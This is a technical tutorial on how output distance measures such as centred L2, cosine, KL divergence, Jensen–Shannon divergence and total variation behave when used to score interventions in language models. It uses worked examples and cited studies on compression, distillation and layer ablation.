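Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.98, "Mary" 0.015 and "John" 0.005, and an intervention swaps the probabilities of the two names. KL is 0.011 over all three tokens but 0.55, 50 times as large, when the probabilities are renormalised over the names alone. Centred L2 is 1.55 in both cases. The smaller KL value measures the effect on the text the model would produce, while the larger measures the effect on its choice between the names if it produces one of them, which is usually what an IOI study is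 meant to measure.

### Padding and masked tokens

An output distance should exclude the logit vector's padding entries and the entries for masked tokens, which the software does not allow the model to produce. Leaving these entries out of both runs is a form of restriction, and it should happen before centring.

A mask usually sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A token masked in both runs contributes nothing to KL but leaves L2 undefined, because L2 requires subtracting one infinite logit from another. If only the second run masks a token, both centred L2 and KL are infinite. Nielsen and colleagues note that a positive lower limit on every probability keeps the logit distance finite.

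Some code masks with a large negative number instead, which can cause a less obvious error. Suppose 100 masked entries stay at −10,000 in both runs while an intervention adds 1 to each of GPT-2's 50,257 real logits. The prediction does not change, but centred L2 is about 10 because the masked entries did not shift. These entries also make cosine distance misleadingly small, since their huge values dominate both vectors. Somasundaram and colleagues apply the Hilbert distance to attention, where a mask hides later words, and avoid such problems by comparing only the visible positions.

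### Changes of basis inside the model

The same model can represent its activations in different coordinates. We could multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and have the next step multiply by its inverse. The outputs would be identical, so every output measure would give the same value.

Distances between activations can change a great deal even when the model's outputs stay the same. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine distance of 0.29. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten and divide it by ten in the next step, they become (10, 1) and (10, 0), with a cosine distance of 0.005. When Picozzi applied random changes of this kind to real models, activation-based measures of similarity between models got steadily worse, while the output-based measure stayed constant to machine precision.

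Researchers can still compare activations within one model, but the result partly reflects the coordinates that training happened to produce. To describe an effect on predictions, they need to measure a change in activations by how much it changes the output. Nielsen and colleagues compare models with measures that ignore invertible linear maps, since two models with identical predictions can have representations that differ by such a map.

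### How the measures compare

No useful measure could have every invariance in this section. Suppose a measure is zero whenever two outputs rank the tokens in the same order, and splitting tokens into equal copies never changes its value. We could split the tokens into such different numbers of copies that, in both outputs, a token with more copies always has a lower probability per copy. Both outputs would then rank the copies in the same order, so the measure would be zero. Since splitting doesn't change its value, it would also be zero for the original outputs, whatever they were.

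A measure should always be shift-invariant, because otherwise it can give different results for identical predictions. Researchers have to choose which other differences matter.

In the table's first three columns, a measure "ignores" a change if it gives zero when that change is the only difference between the runs. The last three columns show how the measure's value changes when we redescribe both runs. "Rises" and "falls" include cases where the value stays the same. For answer scores, the value is the size of the effect on the score, and we assume the chosen tokens stay separate and within the subset.

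| Measure | Common shift | Rescaling | Any order-preserving change | Splitting | Merging | Restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw L2 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Mean squared error | Counts | Counts | Counts | Either | Either | Either |
| Cosine, raw logits | Counts | Ignores | Counts | Either | Either | Either |
| Cosine, centred logits | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Either | Either | Either |
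| Centred L2 | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| KL divergence | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Same | Falls | Either |
| Hilbert distance | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Logit difference | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Same | Same | Same |
| Answer probability | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Falls | Same | Either |
| Answer log-probability | Ignores | Counts | Counts | Same | Same | Either |
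| Accuracy or rank | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Either | Either | Either |

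## What do L2, mean squared error and cosine measure?

L2, mean squared error and cosine distance all treat the logits as a vector and weight every token equally. L2 and mean squared error measure the size of the change in that vector, while cosine distance measures the change in its direction. All three ignore the tokens' probabilities, so they can be large even when the prediction has barely changed. Centring the logits removes the effect of adding the same constant to every logit, but the distances still ignore the probabilities.

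### Mean squared error is a rescaled L2

For one pair of outputs, mean squared error is the squared L2 distance divided by the vocabulary size:

mean squared error = L2² / V

Squaring positive numbers and dividing them by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so L2 and mean squared error always rank components identically on a single prompt, with or without centring.

Mean squared error divides by the vocabulary size, so it can make a large effect look tiny and is hard to interpret if that size isn't given. Somasundaram and colleagues start from a prediction that gives n tokens equal probability, then raise one token's logit by log(n − 1). The token's probability rises from 1/n to 1/2 however large n is, but the centred mean squared error tends to zero as n grows. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the centred mean squared error is only 0.0023, while the centred L2 is 10.8.

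### Averaging over prompts can change the ranking

Most experiments average over many prompts, and L2 and mean squared error can then rank components differently. Suppose patching component A produces an L2 distance of 1 on each of ten prompts, while patching component B produces a distance of 5 on one prompt and 0 on the other nine.

| Average over ten prompts | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
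| Mean L2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared L2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Square root of mean squared L2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Mean L2 ranks A first. Mean squared error is the second row divided by V, so it ranks B first. The reason is a standard identity:

mean of L2² = (mean of L2)² + variance of L2

Mean squared error adds the variance between prompts to the score, so it favours components with rare but large effects. Taking the square root after averaging, as Nielsen and colleagues do, doesn't restore the agreement (see the last row).

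Mean L2 describes the effect on a typical prompt, while mean squared error gives more weight to a component that matters only in special circumstances, such as a head that acts when text repeats, and to a single odd prompt. Plotting the distances for individual prompts would show which of these explains a high mean squared error.

We should compute the distance on each prompt, then average the distances. If we average the logit changes first, opposite changes cancel. For example, a component that raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half would score zero.

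### Cosine removes scale but not shift

Cosine distance does not depend on the scale of the logits, but adding the same constant to every logit can change it, because the shift changes the vector's direction.

The table uses the invented vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits 4, 1 and 1 before either intervention. One intervention lowers the logit of "Mary" to 2, and the other swaps the logits of "Mary" and "John". Each row adds a constant to every logit before and after the intervention, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

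| Constant added to both outputs | Cosine distance when "Mary" falls to 2 | Cosine distance when "Mary" and "John" swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0029 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 |
| Each output centred | 0 | 1.50 |

A large offset makes any two outputs look almost identical. To see why, suppose that both outputs have mean m and standard deviation s over the vocabulary, and let r be the correlation between them. Their dot product is V(rs² + m²), and each has squared length V(s² + m²). Therefore

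raw cosine distance = (1 − r) · s² / (s² + m²)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as the offset m grows. According to Kim's figures, GPT-2's typical offset is around 110. If the logits had a standard deviation of 3, the fraction would be only 0.0007, and so would the raw cosine distance between two uncorrelated outputs.

A change in the offset causes the opposite error. Subtracting 5 from every logit changes 4, 1, 1 to −1, −4, −4 and leaves the prediction the same, but the raw cosine distance between the two is 1.49 out of a maximum of 2.

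Centring both outputs first fixes both errors. The cosine similarity of two centred vectors, or 1 minus their cosine distance, is

Σ (z(t) − z̄)(z′(t) − z̄′) / ( √Σ (z(t) − z̄)² · √Σ (z′(t) − z̄′)² )

where z̄ and z̄′ are the mean logits. This is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of logits, the r in the formula above.

A correlation does not depend on scale. The centred distance in the table is therefore zero when "Mary" falls to 2, because the other two tokens are tied and the centred logits all shrink by the same factor. Centred cosine can show which tokens a component favours, but not how strongly.

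Centred cosine also gives every token the same weight. When two centred outputs have the same length ℓ, (centred L2)² = 2ℓ²(1 − r), where r is their centred cosine, so the two measures are then equally sensitive to changes in unlikely tokens.

### Why unlikely tokens dominate centred L2

In the milk sentence, ten tokens hold nearly 90% of the probability, and the other 50,247 share the rest. If an intervention changes every centred logit by about the same amount, up or down, the top ten contribute 0.02% of the squared distance. Their logits would have to change about 71 times as much as the others to contribute half. Tail tokens, to which the model gives almost no probability, dominate the total because there are so many of them.

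Kadav and colleagues measured how much this matters in their compression study of Phi-4-mini by comparing three equivalent versions of its unembedding matrix: the original, one with the mean row subtracted from every row, and one with four times the mean row subtracted. They tested two compression methods. Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest available value, while the activation-weighted method chooses the available values to protect the weights that multiply typically large activations.

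The table compares the compressed models with the uncompressed one, averaged over 8,176 predictions from 16 Wikipedia articles.

| Compression method | Multiple of mean row subtracted | Centred squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0 | 143,000 | 1.223 |
| Round-to-nearest | 1 | 113,000 | 0.821 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4 | 400,000 | 0.352 |
| Activation-weighted | 0 | 143,000 | 0.935 |
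| Activation-weighted | 1 | 115,000 | 0.583 |
| Activation-weighted | 4 | 294,000 | 0.256 |

Subtracting four times the mean row from the original matrix raised the centred squared error 2.8-fold with round-to-nearest and 2.1-fold with the activation-weighted method, but lowered KL divergence by 71% and 73% respectively. Under both methods, the version with the largest centred error gave the most faithful predictions. Centring had already removed the common shift, so the shift can't explain why the two measures disagree.

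To find the cause, Kadav and colleagues sorted the tokens at each position by the probability that the uncompressed model gave them. These are the results for the activation-weighted method:

| Token's probability | Share of total probability | Centred squared error, original matrix | Centred squared error, four times the mean row subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 84.8% | 35 | 13 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 15.0% | 10,813 | 5,279 |
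| Below one in a million | 0.2% | 132,570 | 288,853 |

The error fell by 61% on the likeliest tokens and by about half on the middle group, but it more than doubled on the tail tokens, and that increase outweighed both reductions in the total. Across all versions and both methods, tail tokens accounted for 92% to 99% of the centred squared error.

The least likely tokens accounted for less than 0.5% of the error once Kadav and colleagues weighted each token by its probability. This weighted error approximates KL divergence and stayed within about 12% of the true KL divergence in all six comparisons. Nearly 72% of the drop in weighted error came from the most likely tokens, and another 28% came from the middle group.

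Tail tokens had 92% of the error, but Kadav and colleagues point out that they also made up 98.75% of the vocabulary, so they would have had nearly all the error even if compression had affected every token equally. Their figures imply that, in the original matrix, the average tail token had less than a sixth of the squared error of the average token outside the tail.

The pattern held with a stronger compression method, GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. Subtracting four times the mean row raised the centred squared error 2.55-fold but cut KL divergence by 61%.

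Dividing the error by the size of the logits doesn't help when comparing models. Kadav and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared length of the original logits for three models:

| Model | Squared error relative to logits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0074 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0029 | 0.041 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0024 | 0.925 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. Phi-4-mini had the smallest relative error, but its absolute squared error was about twelve times that of Qwen3.5, and each unit of error harmed its predictions about six times as much. Using raw logits in the denominator is also a problem, because a large common offset makes the logit vector longer and the relative error smaller.

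Compression alters the unembedding matrix itself, so it can change the logits in patterns that patching a component could not produce. A component affects the logits only through the final residual stream, and the unembedding tends to move the logits of related tokens together. The exact figures for Phi-4-mini may therefore not carry over to patching experiments. But tail tokens outnumber the others in those experiments too, and centred L2 does not discount them.

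### Equal distances can hide very different changes

The 32-outcome example from Somasundaram and colleagues shows that this problem can occur without a large vocabulary. Most of the probability is near the middle of the list, and each change in the table has a mean of zero. The researchers measure the effect with total variation, the amount of probability that moves between outcomes. The KL values below follow from their formulas.

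| Change to the logits | Centred L2 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to outcomes 13–16, subtract 2 from 17–20 | 5.66 | 0.514 | 1.20 |
| Add 1 to outcomes 9–24, subtract 1 from the rest | 5.66 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Add 2 to outcome 16, subtract 2 from outcome 19 | 2.83 | 0.430 | 0.50 |

The first two changes have the same centred L2 distance, but the first moves more than a hundred times as much probability. It favours one group of likely outcomes over another. The second raises all the likely outcomes by the same amount, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. Their total probability can barely increase, because it is already more than 99.5%.

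The third change has half the centred L2 distance of the second but moves more than a hundred times as much probability. If three components had these effects, centred L2 would rank the least important one above a component that moves 43% of the probability.

Centring subtracts the unweighted average over all outcomes. In the second change, that average is zero, so centring removes nothing, even though the change shifts the likely outcomes by almost the same amount. Subtracting a probability-weighted average would remove most of that shift. The same thing could happen in a language model if a component raises every plausible continuation by the same amount relative to tens of thousands of implausible tokens.

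### When unlikely tokens matter

Counting unlikely tokens can be useful when the question is about the model's internal representations. The final representation of a text determines all the logits, including those of tokens the model will almost never produce. A change in the logits of these unlikely tokens can therefore reveal a change in the representation that barely affects the prediction.

Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two models with the same number of representation dimensions, m. Their logit distance, D, is the root mean square of centred L2 over the inputs. They compare representations with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The mean of these correlations is 1 when each representation is a linear function of the other. The theorem states that

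mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (mμ)

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's centred logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least, leaving out directions in which they can't vary at all.

A small enough D therefore guarantees that the two representations are nearly linear functions of each other, but a small KL divergence does not.

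The guarantee weakens as μ gets smaller. μ may be very small in GPT-2 small, because the unembedding shrinks some directions almost to zero. D would then have to be tiny for the theorem to rule anything out.

Most causal interpretability compares two runs of one model, and in that case a simpler argument works. Suppose an intervention changes the final vector, after layer norm, by v. The centred logits change by PWv, where W is the unembedding and P is the centring projection. If σ is the smallest factor by which PW stretches any vector, then

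length of v ≤ centred L2 / σ

A small centred L2 distance therefore limits how far the final representation has moved, provided σ is not close to zero. The guarantee is also weaker for GPT-2 small, because its final representation can move along nearly invisible directions with little effect on the distance.

### How far centred L2 and KL constrain each other

Nielsen and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. The first always holds:

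D² ≥ 2 · KL

where KL is also an average over the inputs. Half the squared distance is therefore an upper limit on KL divergence. If the root mean square of centred L2 is 0.1, KL can be at most 0.005. A very small centred L2 distance is good evidence that an intervention barely changed the prediction. A large one is poor evidence of the opposite. In the compressed Phi-4-mini, half the squared distance was about 70,000, but KL was around 1.

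The second bound requires every token to have a probability of at least τ in both models, with τ below 1/3:

D² ≤ ( 4(log τ)² / τ ) · KL

Under this bound, a small KL divergence would guarantee a small logit distance, but the factor in front is very large for a language model. The probabilities add up to 1, so τ can't exceed 1/V. Even at τ = 1/50,257, the factor is about 24 million, and a KL divergence of 0.01 would allow a distance of up to 485. Real models give many tokens far less probability than that, which raises the limit further. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is informative only when KL is about as small as τ itself. They also show that no proof could improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

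Centred L2 can therefore be huge when KL is tiny, but KL can't be large when centred L2 is tiny.

### The distillation experiments

Nielsen and colleagues also tested the practical consequences using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. One experiment used synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 visible attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes, while the students learned only to match the teacher's output over the classes, using KL divergence, squared logit distance or an L1 version that sums absolute differences. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each model's representation.

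| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained with KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained with L1 logit distance | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained with squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

All three students matched the teacher at naming the class. The student trained with KL had almost completely lost the attributes, since random guessing would score 0.03. The other two kept most of them. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the gap was smaller, with a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 for KL and about 0.77 for both logit distances.

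These results are weaker evidence about KL as a measure than they first appear. On the bird images, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained on KL. The experiment therefore shows that logit distance was a better training target, but not that a student with a lower KL divergence had a worse representation, which is the case the theory warns about.

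Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models. They also note that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be noise, which a student trained to match them would learn. For an intervention on a language model, centred L2 is useful for checking whether the final representation has changed, but it isn't enough to determine whether the change matters to the text the model produces.

### Cosine between hidden states

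Many studies report cosine distance between hidden states, the vectors inside the model, instead of between logits. This measure has a further weakness because later layers can amplify a small change or discard a large one.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested a common method for deciding which layers matter. The method averages, over tokens, the cosine distance between the vectors entering and leaving a layer, and treats the layer as unimportant if it barely changes the vector's direction. They compared this score with the accuracy lost when they removed the layer, using 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo on ten datasets.

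Layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, because removing a layer that turns its input further should reduce accuracy more. But the relationship is weak. A straight-line fit to the cosine score would explain about 21% of the variation in accuracy change for Pythia and 2% for OLMo (the squared correlations).

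Cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is less bad than it sounds, because an exact match is hard to get with 28 ranks, but random ranking would do only slightly worse, with 96.4% wrong. Cosine made what the researchers count as a substantial error in 53.6% of cases.

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that the error has no limit. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any small positive number ε, they construct a transformer that answers every input correctly and has one layer with a cosine score of ε, the lowest in the model. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The construction relies on two mechanisms:

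1. The layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, which the researchers call a snowball effect.
2. Other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer, so their cosine scores are high.

The cosine score also does not reflect differences between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but about 1% on a programming one, while OLMo's cosine scores looked similar across datasets.

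This study concerns hidden states before and after a single layer, so it doesn't show that cosine between final logits is equally unreliable. It uses accuracy as the standard of comparison, which doesn't detect changes that leave the top answer the same.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared KL divergence with cosine on hidden states and cosine on logits. They gave GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as the bank of a river and a bank that holds money. At each layer, they multiplied the word's hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get intermediate logits, a technique called the logit lens.

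In all three models, the cosine distance between the two hidden states peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In Qwen, the median for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. KL divergence between the intermediate predictions was highest in the late layers. Cosine distance between the logits fell in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but kept rising in GPT-2.

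The difference still affected the next-token predictions in the late layers, even though the distances there were smaller. When Scott and colleagues swapped the late-layer hidden states between two sentences, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the sentence that supplied the hidden state.

Part of the disagreement between cosine and KL probably comes from scale. Residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, and the method, as Scott and colleagues describe it, has no layer norm before the unembedding. Longer vectors would then produce larger logits and more confident predictions, which can raise KL divergence without changing cosine distance.

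In a smaller comparison, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of generated tokens whose predictions settle only in a model's last layers, and correlated this share with accuracy on two mathematics competitions (*Think Deep, Not Just Long*). When they used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, to decide when a prediction had settled, the correlations were 0.869 and 0.895. Cosine distance between hidden states gave 0.633 and 0.172, and KL gave −0.698 and 0.409.

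Cosine did worse than Jensen–Shannon divergence on both competitions but better than KL on one. Each correlation was computed from only five groups of answers. Chen and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.5 to all three measures, which have different scales, so some of the gap may be because that cut-off suited Jensen–Shannon divergence best.

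## What does KL divergence measure?

KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the logits relative to one another, weighting each token by the probability the model gave it beforehand. The same logit change therefore counts far more on a likely token than on an unlikely one, whereas centred L2 counts both equally.

### The exact formula

As before, p and p′ are the probabilities before and after an intervention, and d(t) = z′(t) − z(t) is the change in token t's logit. Let E_p[d] = Σ p(t)d(t) be the average of these changes weighted by p. KL(p ‖ p′) is the average of log p(t) − log p′(t), also weighted by p.

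Softmax gives log p(t) = z(t) − log Z and log p′(t) = z(t) + d(t) − log Z′. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging gives

KL(p ‖ p′) = log Z′ − log Z − E_p[d]

The ratio Z′/Z equals Σ exp(z(t)) exp(d(t)) / Z, which is the average of exp(d) under p. Therefore

KL(p ‖ p′) = log E_p[exp(d)] − E_p[d]

Adding a constant c to every logit raises both terms by c, so KL does not change. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the first term is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal only when every logit changes by the same amount. Park and colleagues describe the same formula geometrically, as the gap between log Z, a curved function of the final representation, and its tangent at the reference output.

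Suppose the vocabulary is just "Mary", "John" and "the", and the logits go from 4, 1, 1 to 2, 1, 1. "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.909, so E_p[d] is −1.819. The average of exp(d) is 0.214, and its logarithm is −1.543. KL is the difference, 0.275.

### Small changes and the softmax Fisher matrix

When d is small, exp(d) is approximately 1 + d + d²/2, and log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. Substituting these into the exact formula and dropping higher powers of d leaves

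KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ ( E_p[d²] − E_p[d]² )

This is half the variance of the logit changes under p. In matrix form it is ½ dᵀF(p)d, where

F(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

is the softmax Fisher matrix. Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Change in the logit of "Mary" | Exact KL | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.000423 | 0.000412 |
| +0.1 | 0.000401 | 0.000412 |
| −2 | 0.275 | 0.165 |
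| +2 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The approximation is within 3% of the exact KL for a change of 0.1 but poor for a change of 2. It also gives the same value for an increase and a decrease of the same size, whereas the exact KL is larger for the decrease, because the probability of "Mary" is already high and can fall further than it can rise.

Centred L2 has a similar form, which makes the two easy to compare:

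(centred L2)² = Σ (d(t) − m)²

2 · KL ≈ Σ p(t) (d(t) − E_p[d])²

Centred L2 and KL both add up squared deviations from an average change. Centred L2 uses the plain average m and gives every token a weight of 1, while KL uses the probability-weighted average and gives each token a weight of p(t). This weighting is why the probability-weighted error in Kadav and colleagues' compression study stayed so close to KL.

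In the milk sentence, raising the logit of "Mary" by 1 gives a KL of 0.090. Doing the same for a token with a probability of one in a million gives a KL of 0.0000007. Centred L2 is 1.00 in both cases.

The formula extends to activations inside the model. Suppose an intervention adds a small vector v to a component's activation, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation. The logits then change by about Jv, so KL is about ½ vᵀ(JᵀFJ)v, where JᵀFJ is called the pullback Fisher matrix. Picozzi tested this prediction with 99 measurements on 11 models, adding small perturbations a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through each model. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

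Some activation changes hardly affect the prediction. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared perturbations of equal length in different directions. At almost every layer, perturbations along the leading directions of the pullback Fisher matrix changed KL by orders of magnitude more than those in the remaining directions.

### Which output comes first

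KL is not symmetric. With the reference output first, as in the formulas above, the weights come from the reference run. With the reference second, they come from the run after the intervention:

KL(p′ ‖ p) = E_p′[d] − log E_p[exp(d)]

Lowering "Mary" by 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.275 with the reference distribution first and 0.391 with it second. The two directions give nearly the same value for small changes, but they can differ greatly when a token's probability falls almost to zero or rises from near zero.

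Suppose the reference run gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and an intervention reduces one of them to one in a million. KL is 6.21 with the reference first and 0.69 with it second. If the intervention instead raises a one-in-a-million token to 0.5, the two values swap. KL mainly penalises losing continuations that the original model considered plausible when the reference comes first, and adding implausible ones when it comes second.

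Park and colleagues show this difference by looking for a compromise between two predictions, one favouring "Paris" and the other "Berlin". Minimising the average KL(original ‖ compromise) over the two originals gives a mixture that keeps both cities likely. Minimising the average KL(compromise ‖ original) favours words that have some probability under both predictions, such as "the" and "called", and makes the cities less likely.

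For an ablation or a patch, it is usually better to put the clean run first, because the aim is to measure how much of the original prediction remains. This order also keeps the weights the same for every component tested on a prompt. There is more reason to put the clean run second when studying unwanted new outputs. Researchers should state the direction when they report results.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and squared error

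Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction by comparing each output with their average, q = (p + p′)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. For small changes it is about a quarter of KL, so it ranks components in nearly the same order.

Several 2026 studies use it for interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to measure how close a patched prediction comes to the clean one. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it to KL partly because it remains stable when two predictions have little overlap. In the high-divergence samples inspected for that study, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the divergence. By contrast,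 tail tokens tend to dominate centred L2.

The upper limit of Jensen–Shannon divergence also hides differences between large effects. KL is 6.9 when an intervention cuts an answer's probability from 1 to 0.001, and 13.8 when the probability falls to 0.000001. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 in both cases.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It equals the largest change in the total probability of any set of tokens, which makes it the easiest of these measures to interpret. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of KL:

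total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

A KL of 0.02 guarantees that total variation is at most 0.1, meaning no set of tokens gained or lost more than 10 percentage points of probability. But a small total variation does not guarantee a small KL. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in a hundred million, total variation is only 0.01 but KL is 0.13, and KL keeps growing as the token's probability approaches zero.

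Squared error on probabilities, Σ (p′(t) − p(t))², is at most twice the KL, a bound that Mudarisov and colleagues use in their proofs. It can be small even when a large change is spread over many tokens. If 500 tokens with a probability of 0.001 each drop to zero and 500 others rise from zero to 0.001, half the probability has moved, but the squared error is only 0.001. Moving 0.05 from "Mary" to "John" gives a larger error, 0.005.

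The next table compares the measures on the two examples from the discussion of direction and on a rare token whose probability rises a thousandfold.

| Change in one token's probability | KL, reference first | KL, reference second | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 to 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
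| 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.000002 |

Their behaviour for small logit changes explains much of the difference. Let u(t) = d(t) − E_p[d], the change in token t's logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all tokens. Each token's probability then changes by about p(t)u(t).

| Measure | Approximate value for small changes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
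| KL divergence | ½ Σ p(t) u(t)² | None |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ⅛ Σ p(t) u(t)² | 0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ p(t) · abs(u(t)) | 1 |
| Squared error on probabilities | Σ p(t)² u(t)² | 2 |

Squared error multiplies by the probability twice, so it discounts unlikely tokens even more heavily than KL does.

### KL and the change in loss

Cross-entropy loss depends on which token actually came next. If that token is c, an intervention changes the loss by

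log p(c) − log p′(c) = log E_p[exp(d)] − d(c)

The change in loss can be negative. When the logit of "Mary" falls by 2, the loss rises by 0.46 if "Mary" was correct but falls by 1.54 if "John" was correct.

KL is the average of these loss changes when we draw the correct token from the model's own reference prediction. Here it is 0.909 × 0.46 − 0.091 × 1.54, or about 0.28. Researchers can compute KL on any text because they don't have to know the correct answer. It measures how far the model has moved from its original prediction, even if that prediction was bad.

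On real text, the average loss change equals KL only if the model's probabilities match how often each token occurs. For a small intervention, any mismatch adds a term proportional to the intervention's size, while KL is proportional to the size squared. Halving the intervention therefore cuts KL to a quarter but may only halve the loss change.

Mudarisov and colleagues confirmed this difference by making small changes to hidden states. A linear term alone predicted the change in loss nearly as well as the linear and Fisher terms together, and much better than the Fisher term alone. The Fisher term predicted KL from the unperturbed prediction well once the changes were large enough to measure reliably.

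### No sign, but no cancellation

Like any output distance, KL has no sign, so correcting a wrong answer can score the same as breaking a right one.

KL is never negative, so it can detect effects that would cancel in a signed measure. For example, ablating entropy neurons barely changes the average loss, probably because it lowers the loss on some predictions and raises it on others. Both kinds of change increase the average KL, as does leaving the negative heads out of a circuit.

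We can recover the direction of an effect by reporting the change in the correct answer's log-probability alongside KL. The individual terms p(t) log(p(t)/p′(t)) also have signs, so listing the largest in magnitude shows which tokens lost probability and which gained it. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which studies the effect of skipping one of a model's blocks, similarly combines several measures. It mainly uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, with KL, the change in loss, and the change in the gap between the top two logits as checks.

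### Unrelated changes and rare tokens

KL covers the whole prediction, so in an IOI experiment it also counts a shift in probability from "the" to "them". A head that affects only such words could rank above a weak name mover. If we want to find the components that choose between the names, we can avoid this by merging the other tokens, restricting the comparison to the names, or using logit difference. Covering every token is useful for checking that an intervention has no side effects, because we don't have to guess in advance which tokens might change.

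The opposite problem arises when the interesting token is rare. In the earlier table, a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, but KL with the reference first is only 0.001. In a million samples from this context, the model would produce the token about a thousand times instead of once. Putting the reference second raises KL about sixfold, to 0.006, which could still be lost among ordinary effects. A researcher who knows which token matters should measure its log-probability directly; here it rises by 6.9. Otherwise, a list of the largest log-probability changes would include the token, along with many changes of no practical importance.

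### Predictions that are nearly certain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that KL was unreliable when a model was almost sure of its answer. They studied whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. One of their tests stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, leaving only the reasoning, and measures the KL divergence from the normal answer distribution. A large value should mean the model was bypassing its reasoning.

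In a model trained to repair code, this KL value depended strongly on the entropy of the normal answer distribution, but it did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. A gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. It is a share of a total and can't exceed 1, which may partly explain its stability.

The exact formula suggests how confidence could have this effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the top token's logit:

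| Amount subtracted from the top logit | KL if the token had a probability of 0.5 | KL if it had a probability of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 4.31 | 3.13 |

For a confident prediction, KL stays close to zero until the intervention has removed most of the top token's lead, and then it rises steeply. Two components with similar effects on the logits can therefore have very different KL values on prompts where the model's confidence differs. When KL is tiny, rounding can also make the computed value inaccurate or even negative.

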